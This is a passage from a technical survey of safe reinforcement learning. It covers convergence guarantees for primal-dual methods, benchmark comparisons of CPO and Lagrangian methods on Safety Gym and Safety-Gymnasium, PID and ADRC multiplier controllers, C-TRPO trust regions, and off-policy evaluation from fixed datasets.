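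The strongest results are those of Lu and colleagues. Their algorithm repeats two steps, and then finishes with a third:

1. Take K natural-gradient steps on the penalised reward plus the entropy bonus, with λ held fixed.
2. Measure the cost return and update λ with the shrinking rule.
3. After the last round, hold λ fixed and train a policy for it to high accuracy. This is the policy to deploy.

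If K is large enough for the algorithm to solve the first step accurately in every round, it needs about 1/ε² policy-gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, to return a policy whose reward shortfall and excess cost are both of order ε. That inner loop makes the method cumbersome, and people usually run primal-dual methods with a single policy step per round. In that case, the first version of the proof gives 1/ε⁵ evaluations.

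Solving the first round accurately improves this to 1/ε^3.5, because the policy then starts very close to the best reply. Near that point, a natural-gradient step roughly squares the error instead of reducing it by a constant factor. λ moves only slightly between rounds, so one step per round is enough to keep the policy close to the best reply. The exponent falls to 2.75 with two steps per round and to about 2.4 with three.

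The next table compares these results for tabular policies, using the rates that Lu and colleagues list. Its last column omits all constants, so it shows only how the exponents affect the count.

| Method | Evaluations | Must every state be a possible start? | Other conditions | Count at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD | 1/ε⁶ | Yes | One constraint; every action keeps a minimum probability | 10¹² |
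| OPG-PD | log(1/ε) | Yes | One constraint; constants may be unbounded | about 5 |
| Lu and colleagues, inner loop | 1/ε² | No | Solves a problem in every round | 10⁴ |
| Lu and colleagues, one step per round | 1/ε^3.5 | No | Solves the first round accurately | 10⁷ |

The constants in these counts also matter. OPG-PD has by far the best theoretical rate, but its count includes a constant factor that depends on the problem and may be arbitrarily large.

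Most earlier proofs assume that an episode can start in any state with positive probability. Most real tasks violate this assumption. For example, a robot may always start at its charging station. Removing the assumption is arguably a bigger advance than the exponent. Ying and colleagues had already reached 1/ε² in 2022 with an inner loop, but they needed the assumption and a more complicated update for λ.

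Strict feasibility is still necessary because it caps λ. The rates above also assume exact values for every action. Lu and colleagues extend the result to log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. These features must be able to represent the action values with an error of order ε⁴, or about 10⁻⁸ at ε = 0.01. Their theory doesn't cover neural networks, and they leave large control tasks to future work. In a small test, after a grid search tuned each method's settings, their one-step method reached the optimum without oscillating and faster than five earlier last-iterate methods.

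### Switching off the noise

A stochastic policy may be unacceptable even if it is a single policy with a proven cost. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, train with noise and then remove it for the final policy. Their algorithm, C-PG, can add noise either to each action or to the policy's weights at the start of each episode, in which case it acts deterministically until the episode ends. It regularises the multiplier but not the policy, and handles several constraints and continuous actions.

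The deployed policy has a different cost from the noisy policy that the algorithm measured. Montenegro and colleagues assume that returns change smoothly with the actions and weights, so a small amount of noise can change the cost only a little.

Their proof depends on gradient domination, meaning the Lagrangian's gradient can be small only where the policy is nearly optimal for the given λ. This rules out poor local optima. Under the weaker form of the assumption, the last noisy policy reaches an error of ε after about 1/ε² updates with exact gradients, or 1/ε⁶ with gradients estimated from samples. Lu and colleagues object that the constants in an earlier version of this result may be unbounded. Another method, which explores without adding noise of its own, needs about 1/ε¹⁸ samples, which is 10¹⁸ even for ε = 0.1.

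C-PG also requires the Lagrangian to have a saddle point, a pair of policy and multiplier that are best replies to each other. The available actions determine whether a deterministic policy can be part of one. If the agent in the fast/slow example could set any speed x between 0 and 1, with reward and cost both equal to x, then always choosing x = 0.3 would be an optimal deterministic policy. With only two actions, the best feasible deterministic policy earns 0 while the dual function's minimum is 0.3, and no training method can close that gap unless the policy uses randomness or memory.

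### Keeping the multiplier running

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the agent memory by making the multiplier λ part of the state and continuing to update it after training. During training, the agent learns a policy π(a|s, λ) that responds optimally to every value of λ in some range. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with λ as an extra input. Once deployed, the agent repeatedly acts for a fixed number of steps, compares its measured costs with the limits, and updates λ.

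The switching that makes the last iterate unreliable now produces the right behaviour. In the fast/slow example, once the cycle has begun, the deployed agent goes fast in exactly three of every ten decisions. This is steadier than choosing fast at random with probability p = 0.3, where the number of fast choices in ten has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the long-run average of the costs in a single run satisfies every limit. This is stronger than a guarantee about the expected cost. The expected long-run reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where B is the largest possible difference between one step's cost and the limit. With η = 0.5 and B = 0.7, the bound on the loss in fast/slow is 0.12, though the actual loss is zero. The theorem assumes strict feasibility, accurate best replies and costs that, on average, reflect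 the long-run cost of the policy for the current λ. It does not guarantee that the policy for any particular λ is close to optimal, so the guarantee no longer applies if the user freezes λ.

Because the theorem is about long-run averages, it suits an agent that patrols a building indefinitely better than one that performs a single short task. An agent that starts with λ = 0 goes fast in five of its first ten decisions. Starting at λ = 1.05 avoids this, but the user needs to know roughly where the multiplier will settle. The approach also assumes that later restraint can make up for earlier violations, which is reasonable for battery use but not for injuries.

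### Tightening the limit

Most of these theorems still allow the cost to exceed the limit d by up to ε. The standard remedy is to train with a stricter limit, d − u, where u is at least ε. The policy's cost may then exceed d − u but not d.

If the theorem is about an average, tightening the limit makes the average feasible but does not change the individual policies. With a limit of 0.28, the fast/slow learner with exact best replies goes fast in 28% of rounds, and the policy in each of those rounds still has a cost of 1. With a last-iterate theorem, tightening makes the final policy feasible. Ding and colleagues (2023) and Montenegro and colleagues both describe this use of tightening.

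The lost reward depends on how far below the limit d a policy's cost return can be. Suppose a safe policy has a cost return of d − m, where m is at least u. Averaging its visit frequencies with those of the best policy that meets the limit, with weight u/m on the safe policy, gives a policy with a cost return of at most d − u. The loss in reward is at most u/m times the difference between the two original policies' reward returns. A small u therefore sacrifices little reward when m is large, but the loss can be large when no policy gets far below the limit.

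Bai, Bedi and colleagues used a tightened limit to reach zero violation with about 1/ε² samples, while the best earlier method needed 1/ε⁵. They assumed a generative model, a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action. Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022) combined tightening with NPG-PD for general policies, including continuous states and actions. Their reward guarantee includes an extra error for whatever the chosen policy class can't represent.

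### Why strict feasibility takes more data

A learner in the real world has no generative model and must reach each state by acting. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, work out how many episodes it then needs. They consider problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where each step's reward and cost are between 0 and 1. There is no discounting, and m is now the largest margin by which any policy stays under the limit. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the learner needs

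- SAH³/ε² episodes if the returned policy may exceed the limit by ε, and
- SAH⁵/(ε²m²) episodes if it may not exceed the limit at all.

In both cases, the reward may be up to ε below the optimum. The first number matches a known lower bound for problems with no constraint, so adding a cost limit requires essentially no extra data as long as small violations are acceptable.

The second number follows from the price of tightening. Returns are at most H, so training with the limit d − u loses at most uH/m in reward. To keep this loss below ε/2, the learner can tighten by no more than

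u = mε / (2H)

It must therefore estimate the cost to within u, which is much smaller than ε. Statistical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so replacing ε with u in the first formula gives 4SAH⁵/(ε²m²), which matches the second formula except for the constant.

With H = 100, m = 10 and ε = 1, the tightening is 0.05 on a cost that can reach 100, and strict feasibility needs roughly 100 times as many episodes as approximate feasibility. With m = 1, the factor is about 10,000. No algorithm can avoid this increase in general, because the episode count for strict feasibility also matches a lower bound. That bound was proved for learning with a generative model, but it also applies to learners that must act step by step, because a learner with a generative model could always imitate them.

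Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm returns a mixture of policies, and each episode's policy is itself a mixture of many primal-dual iterates. The zero-violation guarantee therefore applies to the expected cost over all the draws, and some policies in the mixture may exceed the limit. The algorithm may also exceed the limit while learning, and the user has to supply m in advance.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both kinds of violation in small problems with several rewards. Their learner is given a policy that meets every limit with room to spare, such as a cautious rule-based driving controller, along with that policy's costs. It then runs only policies that satisfy the limits under a pessimistic estimate of cost, so with high probability every policy it runs is feasible. The average of their visit frequencies is then feasible too, and the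 algorithm converts that average into a single policy whose shortfall, on the paper's combined measure of the rewards, shrinks as 1/√T over T episodes.

If the learner knows the safe policy but not its costs, it can estimate them cautiously and still avoid violations. If it knows neither, it first has to find a safe policy by trial and error, so the total violation is no longer zero, but it stays below a constant however long the learner continues.

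## Whether the limit holds during training in benchmark tests

The guarantees in the previous sections need exact values, small state spaces or other conditions that large neural networks don't meet, so only experiments can show whether the limit holds for the algorithms used in practice. The 2017 experiments favoured CPO over a primal-dual baseline. Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including CPO's lead author, tested both kinds of method on a larger and harder set of tasks and got the opposite result.

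### The Safety Gym results

The Safety Gym benchmark simulates robots that move around a cluttered floor. "Point" is a simple robot that turns and drives, "Car" steers with two wheels, and "Doggo" walks on four legs with twelve joints. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing the right button and pushing a box to a target. The obstacles include marked hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. Each robot and task is tested at two obstacle densities, which makes 18 tasks with a limit. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

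Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and its expected undiscounted total cost may not exceed 25. Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on each task with three random seeds: PPO and TRPO, which ignore the cost; their primal-dual versions, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian; and CPO. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, relative to PPO.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
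|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

Violation is the excess over the limit at the end of training, divided by PPO's excess. In a task where the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode and PPO averages 100, PPO's excess is 75. A violation of 0.593 then corresponds to about 69 unsafe steps per episode, and one of 0.018 to about 26.

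CPO kept 78% of PPO's return but removed only about two-fifths of PPO's cost above the limit. The primal-dual methods removed more than 97% of that excess but lost at least two-thirds of PPO's return. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, so CPO's higher return doesn't count in its favour.

The averages hide large differences between robots. With Point, CPO earned as much as PPO and had a violation of 0.353, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 with a violation of 0.014. With Doggo, CPO ended slightly further over the limit than PPO, which ignores the cost. The primal-dual methods came close to the limit with Doggo but earned almost nothing (0.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.054 for TRPO-Lagrangian). PPO had learned to walk and complete these tasks, so the difficulty was combining walking with safety, which none of the constrained methods managed.

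### Measuring harm over the whole of training

The last column of the table covers all of training, while the other two cover only the end. The cost rate is the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25 per episode, a run that exactly meets the limit on average has a cost rate of 0.025.

Ray and colleagues expected this choice to be controversial. They prefer the rate to the total because it makes runs of different lengths comparable. They also count every cost, including costs within the limit, because equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of harm. Milosevic and colleagues instead use cost regret, which adds up only the excess over the limit at each update.

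Cost rate and cost regret can rank learners differently, because cost rate is an average and doesn't show swings around the limit. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, a learner that alternates between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that always has 25, but its cost regret grows by 25 at every other update. A learner that always has 24 has no cost regret, although it does nearly as much harm as the other two.

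Even a learner that meets the limit takes many unsafe steps during training. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a cost rate of 0.025 means 250,000 unsafe steps in one run. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, so the same rate allows 2.5 million. Ray and colleagues note that methods like these, which do not store past experience, must keep having unsafe contacts to learn about them. They therefore recommend work on methods that use memory or a learned model of the environment.

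### Why CPO exceeded the limit

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation error. In his thesis, Achiam infers more specifically that CPO's cost prediction was wrong, because the results indicated that CPO had kept the predicted cost within the limit.

Primal-dual methods also use approximations, but they correct for the errors over time. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the true cost after every update is 10 higher than predicted. A CPO agent at a cost of 35 looks for a policy with a predicted cost of 25, gets one with a true cost of 35, and repeats this indefinitely. While the cost stays at 35, a primal-dual method adds 10η to the multiplier λ after each update, where η is the multiplier's step size. The penalty therefore grows until the measured cost falls to 25.

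Some features of the test may have made CPO look worse than it is. Ray and colleagues tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warn that their results don't show the best any of them can do. They also left out cost shaping, the learned safety margin from the original CPO paper. This probably doesn't fully explain CPO's results, since it stayed close to the limit without shaping in one of the 2017 tests. The amount of data may matter more. Each update used 30 episodes for Point and Car and 60 for Doggo, compared with 200 for the ant in 2017. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 40, an average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 7, more than a quarter of the limit.

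How far CPO exceeds the limit also depends on its implementation. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared its implementation of CPO with the one in OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents library. On four navigation tasks, OpenAI's version ended with costs of 2.0 to 3.7 times the limit, and *Safety-Gymnasium*'s with 1.1 to 1.8 times. The *Safety-Gymnasium* version also earned less reward. When the Point robot had to press buttons, for example, that version's return was 0.12 of PPO's, compared with 0.70 for OpenAI's.

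### The ranking in later benchmarks

Safety-Gymnasium adds two robots, an ant and a racing car, and more tasks to Safety Gym. Its main single-robot comparison covers 20 navigation tasks and six tasks with a speed limit. The next table summarises the navigation results at the end of training. CPPO-PID is PPO with a more responsive multiplier, explained later in this section.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 20 | Median cost (limit = 1) | Median return (PPO = 1) |
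|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| CPPO-PID | 9 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 1.1 | 0.66 |
| CPO | 8 | 1.1 | 0.57 |
| RCPO | 7 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 1.2 | 0.30 |

The gap between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian was huge in 2019 but is very small here. TRPO-Lagrangian earned a slightly higher return, and both met the limit in only eight tasks. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often but earned about a quarter of PPO's return.

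The speed-limit tasks were easier, perhaps because they involve much less randomness. CPO, RCPO and CPPO-PID met the limit in all six. Not every safe method did, although Ji and colleagues write that they all did. In their results, for instance, TRPO-Lagrangian ended at 2.38 times the limit with the humanoid.

During training, PPO-Lagrangian's costs were far above or far below the limit more of the time, while CPO's stayed closer to it. A method whose costs swing widely can still finish within the limit, so the count of tasks within the limit may overstate how well PPO-Lagrangian controls costs.

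*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sets the cost limit to zero. Its benchmark has eight types of robot, including robot arms and a drone, and all its methods build on the same version of TRPO. Primal-dual and penalty methods were the safest group overall. CPO and a variant called PCPO, which follows each reward update with a projection back towards the limit, earned about as much reward as unconstrained TRPO but had higher costs than the primal-dual and penalty methods, especially with complex robots. None of these methods eliminated violations.

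A limit of zero affects this ranking because λ can then only rise, which helps primal-dual methods rank higher on safety but lower on reward. They struggled to earn any reward in the robot-arm tasks. A variant in which a neural network learns a separate multiplier for each state earned more reward in every type of task, but had somewhat higher costs in most of them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested methods that correct each unsafe action just before the robot takes it. These methods worked well with simple robots but not with complex ones such as the ant, for which predicting the cost of an action is much harder.

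Even with a shared limit of zero, the methods don't rank in a consistent order. In the 2025 tests by Wagner and colleagues, CPO had a lower average cost than RCPO in all seven tasks. The 2019 result therefore does not show that primal-dual methods are safer in general. The ranking changes with the task, the limit and the implementation. Researchers have since tried to fix both kinds of method.

### The multiplier as an integral controller

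*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the choice of λ as a control engineering problem. A controller adjusts an input to keep a measured quantity at a target, as a thermostat adjusts heating to keep a room at a set temperature. Here the measured quantity is the cost return, the target is the limit d, and the input is λ.

As long as λ stays above zero, repeating the usual update gives

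λ = λ₀ + K_I × (sum of all past values of J_C − d)

where λ₀ is the initial multiplier and K_I is the step size. Engineers call this integral control, because the input depends on the accumulated error. It removes any lasting error, since λ can settle only when the cost equals the limit, but it reacts late. λ keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, so the penalty peaks too late and the cost overshoots.

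The fast/slow example shows this in an equation. Let the policy's single weight be p itself, and let the updates be small enough to treat time as continuous. Then

dp/dt = 1 − λ

dλ/dt = K_I(p − 0.3)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −K_I(p − 0.3)

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. If p starts at 0.5 with λ = 1, it swings between 0.5 and 0.1 forever. A larger K_I makes the spring stiffer, so the swings get faster but don't die out.

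Most problems have some natural friction. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis in which Platt and Barr derived the same kind of equation for general problems. In that equation, the friction comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint, and the system converges if there is enough friction. The fast/slow example has no friction because its reward and cost are both linear in p.

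### Adding proportional and derivative terms

A proportional term makes λ respond to the current excess as well as the accumulated one. With K_P(p − 0.3) added to λ, the equation becomes

d²p/dt² = −K_I(p − 0.3) − K_P dp/dt

The new proportional term acts as friction. With K_I = K_P = 1 and the same starting point, p falls to about 0.267, rises to 0.305 and then settles at 0.3. Stooke and colleagues prove that, in general, this term can add friction but never remove it.

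Proportional control alone would leave the fast/slow learner above the limit of 0.3. The learner settles only at λ = 1, and if λ were K_P(p − 0.3) with K_P = 10, this would happen at p = 0.4, a third over the limit. The integral term removes this error.

A derivative term responds to how fast the cost is changing, so it can raise λ before the cost reaches the limit. In the spring equation it acts as extra mass. This slows the approach to the limit, but it also makes the existing friction less effective, and Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be unstable. They apply it only when the cost is rising, so that it resists increases in cost without holding back decreases. The complete controller is called PID, after its three terms, and performs these steps at each update:

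1. Measure the excess, Δ = J_C − d.
2. Update the accumulated excess, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
3. Measure the increase in cost since an earlier update, D = max(0, J_C − J_C,earlier).
4. Set λ = max(0, K_PΔ + K_I I + K_D D).

Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has risen from 15 to 22, I is zero, and K_P and K_D are both 0.1. The proportional term is −0.3 and the derivative term is 0.7, so λ is 0.4 even though the cost is still within the limit. The plain update would leave λ at zero.

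Cost estimates are noisy and the derivative term amplifies noise, so in their experiments Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages and measured the increase in cost over 15 updates instead of one. They also divided the penalised objective by 1 + λ, so that a sudden rise in λ changes the direction of the policy update without making it much larger.

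The proportional term has a precedent. Achiam shows in his thesis that adding a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, a technique from 1969, leads to the same proportional-integral rule for λ. The control interpretation adds the derivative term and suggests ways of tuning all three terms.

### What PID control achieved

Stooke and colleagues combined the controller with PPO and tested it on four Safety Gym tasks. In the task where the Doggo robot presses buttons, the plain update made the cost swing around the limit throughout training, and adding a proportional term largely stopped the swings.

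Raising K_I can also suppress the swings, but it reduces reward. When Stooke and colleagues raised K_I a hundredfold on the same task, the multiplier jumped between values that imposed almost no penalty and values that left hardly any weight on reward. The costs were well controlled, but the robot learned less. Proportional control kept both the cost and the penalty fairly steady, so the robot could learn from reward at every update.

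In tests with the integral gain K_I set between 0.0001 and 1, adding proportional control reduced the total excess cost during training on all four tasks whenever K_I was below about 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. This robustness is useful because nobody knows the right K_I in advance, and finding it by trial and error means more training runs that violate the limit.

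Another test raised the limit for Point from 10 to 35 midway through training. With derivative control, the cost rose more gradually towards the new limit and overshot it less. A gradual rise gives people monitoring a system more time to step in.

The right penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy the same but makes the optimal λ 10 times as large, so every setting of the controller needs to change. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. With this rescaling, learning was nearly identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

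They describe their results as a new state of the art on Safety Gym. However, three of the four tasks used limits of 50 or 200 instead of 25, and their network was larger and had a memory, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Ray and colleagues. On Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues found that PID control reduced the time PPO spent far above the limit. But at the end of training, CPPO-PID met the limit in nine navigation tasks, compared with 14 for PPO-Lagrangian, and its median return was less than half as high. One set of PID gains apparently doesn't suit every task.

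### Estimating and cancelling disturbances

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, try to make the gains easier to choose. ADRC stands for active disturbance rejection control, a technique that lumps everything unknown about a system into one quantity, estimates it while the system runs, and cancels it. They model the cost as

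d²J_C/dt² = f − λ

where f is the disturbance. It includes the pull of reward on the policy, sampling noise and the changing behaviour of the agent. (The paper has a plus sign before λ, but its final update rule corresponds to a minus, since a larger penalty should lower the cost.) A filter called an observer estimates f from the measured costs, and λ includes this estimate so that the two cancel.

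ADRC also replaces the fixed limit d with a moving target r(t), which starts at the first policy's cost and approaches d smoothly. If the first policy has a cost of 60 and the limit is 25, the target might be 51 after ten updates and 26 after 50. The method allows these early violations to avoid the abrupt correction that causes overshoot. If the first policy is well under the limit, the target rises towards d.

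Let e = J_C − r be the distance from the moving target. Substituting the observer's formula into the rule for λ gives

λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)e + (k₂ + ω)de/dt + ωk₁∫e dt − d²r/dt²

Here k₁ and k₂ are gains that the user chooses, and ω sets how quickly the observer adapts. The observer no longer appears as a separate part. The first three terms form a PID controller whose gains depend on one another, and the fourth term disappears when the target is fixed. Zhang and colleagues present PID as a special case of their method, but one can also view their method as PID control with a moving target and a rule for choosing one of the gains. That rule sets ω above a bound they derive for stability, using estimates of how strongly the disturbance responds to changes in cost.

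They tested the method with four reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows the percentage of training during which the cost exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm and task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, car pushing a box | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO, racing car to a goal | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO, car pushing a box | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TRPO, racing car to a goal | 64 | 49 | 34 |
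| DDPG, car pushing a box | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| DDPG, racing car to a goal | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3, car pushing a box | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3, racing car to a goal | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the fewest violations in all eight comparisons. The improvement was small for DDPG and TD3, the two off-policy algorithms, on the racing-car task. Even with ADRC, the agents exceeded the limit for 29% to 71% of training, which would make them unsuitable wherever each violation does real harm.

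The abstract reports reductions of up to 74% in the frequency of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. These figures match the reductions relative to PID in a single setting of a sensitivity test, PPO on the racing-car task with k₁ = 0.01. In that test, the agent was over the limit for 20% of training with k₁ = 0.01, 70% with k₁ = 1 and 79% with PID. All three values of k₁ that Zhang and colleagues tried beat PID, but the results depend so much on k₁ that the method still needs tuning.

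Much of the reduction in time spent over the limit seems to come from the moving target. On the racing-car task with PPO, the full method was over the limit for 33% of training. Without the moving target this rose to 65%, and without the automatic choice of ω to 54%.

### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

All these controllers respond to a cost after measuring it. CPO instead tries to rule out unsafe policies before the agent runs them, but the limit affects its updates only when the policy is already close to it. Milosevic and colleagues' method, C-TRPO, changes the shape of the trust region so that the limit affects updates from further away.

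C-TRPO keeps the trust region's radius δ but adds a second term to the KL divergence:

D_C = D_KL + βD_φ

The weight β sets how cautious the method is. D_φ depends on the margin, the distance between a policy's cost return and the limit. If the current policy has margin m and the new one is predicted to cost A more, then

D_φ = φ(m − A) − φ(m) + φ′(m)A

The function φ is convex and becomes infinitely steep as the margin shrinks to zero. Two possible choices are −log x and x log x. Outside the limit, where m − A is negative, the method sets the divergence to infinity, so no trust region can include such a policy. The update maximises the predicted reward within the region, as TRPO does, with no separate cost constraint.

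The table applies this to the fast/slow example with δ = 0.01 and β = 1, giving the highest probability of choosing "fast" that each method can reach in one update.

| Method | From p = 0.2 | From p = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 0.258 | 0.345 |
| CPO | 0.258 | 0.3 |
| C-TRPO with x log x | 0.234 | 0.296 |
| C-TRPO with −log x | 0.213 | 0.283 |

From p = 0.2, CPO takes the same step as TRPO because a single step cannot yet reach the limit, while C-TRPO already takes a smaller one. With −log x, an update can use up at most about 13% of the remaining margin, so the policy approaches the limit without reaching it. Milosevic and colleagues use x log x in their experiments because it performed better. It allows larger steps near the limit, as the table shows.

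In problems with several actions and states, the extra term mostly shortens steps in directions that change the cost. The policy can still move freely in other directions, so it tends to move along the limit rather than directly toward it.

If the agent could compute the exact divergence, every policy would be feasible as long as the first one was. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that the policy never leaves the safe set and converges to the constrained optimum in the limit of very small steps, given exact gradients and a policy class that can represent every policy. Methods that add a similar barrier to the reward don't converge to this optimum, because the barrier changes which policy is best. C-TRPO leaves the objective unchanged and changes only the path towards the optimum.

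### When sampling error leaves the policy unsafe

In practice, C-TRPO has to estimate both the current margin and the change in cost from samples, and it predicts the change the same way CPO does. Its worst-case bound on the next policy's cost has the same form as CPO's, but the error term is smaller when β is positive. Sampling error can still push the policy over the limit, where the new divergence is undefined.

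The algorithm then drops the second term and takes ordinary TRPO steps that only reduce the cost, much like CPO's recovery steps. CPO resumes optimizing reward as soon as one update can satisfy the limit, which leaves the policy right at the limit. C-TRPO continues to reduce the cost until it reaches a lower threshold, 80% of the limit in the experiments. With a limit of 25, a policy whose cost exceeds 25 has to come down to 20 before the algorithm optimizes reward again. This gap, known as hysteresis, stops the agent from crossing back and forth over the limit. It also returns the policy to a region where divergence estimates are more reliable.

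Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on four navigation and four speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds and 10 million steps each. C-TRPO's average return was close to that of the best methods. Its final policies were within the limit on average, unlike those of CPO, and it had clearly less cost regret than the other methods with high returns. TRPO-Lagrangian also ended within the limit but accumulated more regret during training because its cost swung further around the limit. P3O, a penalty method, had the lowest regret, but its cost stayed so far below the limit that this reduced its reward.

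Violations increased when Milosevic and colleagues removed either the modified trust region or the hysteresis. In most tasks the regret levelled off during training, which suggests that the estimates improve with time and that the risk is greatest early on. Milosevic and colleagues give no guarantee for a finite number of samples, and their method depends on accurate cost estimates. The return began to fall when β exceeded 1, partly because the added term is noisier than the KL divergence.

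## Why the guarantees do not carry over to a fixed dataset

All the methods so far correct their mistakes by running the policy they are training. If the learner underestimates a policy's cost, the next episodes reveal the error. An offline learner gets no further episodes until someone deploys the policy, and by then the error can do harm.

### The measurements that need new episodes

A primal-dual method usually runs the current policy to measure its cost return before updating the multiplier λ. RCPO measures its constraint this way, and Tessler and colleagues rely on this measurement to ensure that the final policy meets the limit.

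To predict a new policy's cost, CPO uses the current policy's cost return and its cost advantages, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. Achiam and colleagues chose this prediction to avoid off-policy evaluation, which they call challenging. They assume that the agent has samples of the states the current policy visits, but a fixed dataset contains such samples only for the behaviour policy. A learner could copy the behaviour policy and take one CPO step, but the next step would need states from the new policy.

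CPO's error bound holds for any two policies, so the learner could instead keep predicting costs from the original data, but the bound grows as the learned policy moves away from the behaviour policy. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and an average total variation distance of 0.5, the bound is 495, which is almost five times the highest possible cost return when each step costs at most 1.

Offline, all three methods therefore have to estimate one policy's cost return from data that another policy collected. This is off-policy evaluation.

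### Reweighting recorded episodes

Importance weighting gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If b is the behaviour policy and π the new one, an episode has the weight

w = [π(a₀|s₀) / b(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × …

The estimate is the average of w times the episode's total cost, and it is unbiased. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in w and the method needs no model of the environment.

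Suppose the behaviour policy in the fast/slow example chose fast with probability 0.1, and we want to estimate the cost of a policy with p = 0.3. Each fast decision in the data gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. If 100 of 1,000 decisions were fast, the estimate is 100 × 3 / 1,000 = 0.3. Its standard error is about 0.028, about twice what we would get by running the new policy for 1,000 decisions.

Longer episodes make this worse because the weights multiply. With 100 such decisions per episode, the weights still have an expected value of 1, but their variance is about 10¹⁶. A typical weight is about 0.00001, and the expected value is 1 only because of episodes with very large weights, which are so rare that few datasets contain any. The estimated cost is therefore usually close to zero, and a costly policy looks safe. The problem is mild when the policies are similar. If the behaviour policy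 had chosen fast with probability 0.25, the variance over 100 decisions would be below 3.

Two refinements reduce the error. One weights each step's cost only by the decisions up to that step. The other divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which adds some bias but usually makes the estimate more accurate.

*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) lists two requirements for this kind of method: the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the new policy might take, and the evaluator must know how probable each recorded action was. Medical records don't contain a physician's action probabilities, so the evaluator has to estimate them. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) bounds the resulting bias, but the bound grows exponentially with episode length. For example, if every estimated probability is 5% too high,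 the weight of a 100-step episode is less than 1% of its correct value.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced an alternative called fitted Q evaluation, or FQE. It learns the new policy's cost action values by repeated regression:

1. Start with any function Q₀.
2. For each recorded step from s to s′ with action a and cost c, compute the target c + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where Q is the latest function and π(s′) is the action the new policy would take in s′.
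3. Fit a new function to these targets, and repeat from step 2.
4. After K rounds, average the predicted cost of the new policy's actions over the starting states.

FQE doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities, and it doesn't multiply weights together, so it avoids products that can become very large. In fast/slow, where each action has a fixed cost, regression gives exactly 0.3 as soon as the data contain one fast and one slow decision. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) analyses single-decision problems in general and shows that when average outcomes differ between actions, importance weighting has an extra source of error that regression largely avoids.

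FQE's weakness is in step 2, where the target uses the predicted cost of π(s′) even if nobody ever took that action in a similar state. The estimate then depends on how the fitted function extrapolates, and the resulting bias may not show up as noise. The estimate is also less accurate if the function can't represent the true values or if K is too small.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines the two approaches by starting from a regression estimate and using importance weights to correct its errors on the recorded steps. The resulting estimate is unbiased and, in benchmark tests, much more accurate than importance weighting alone.

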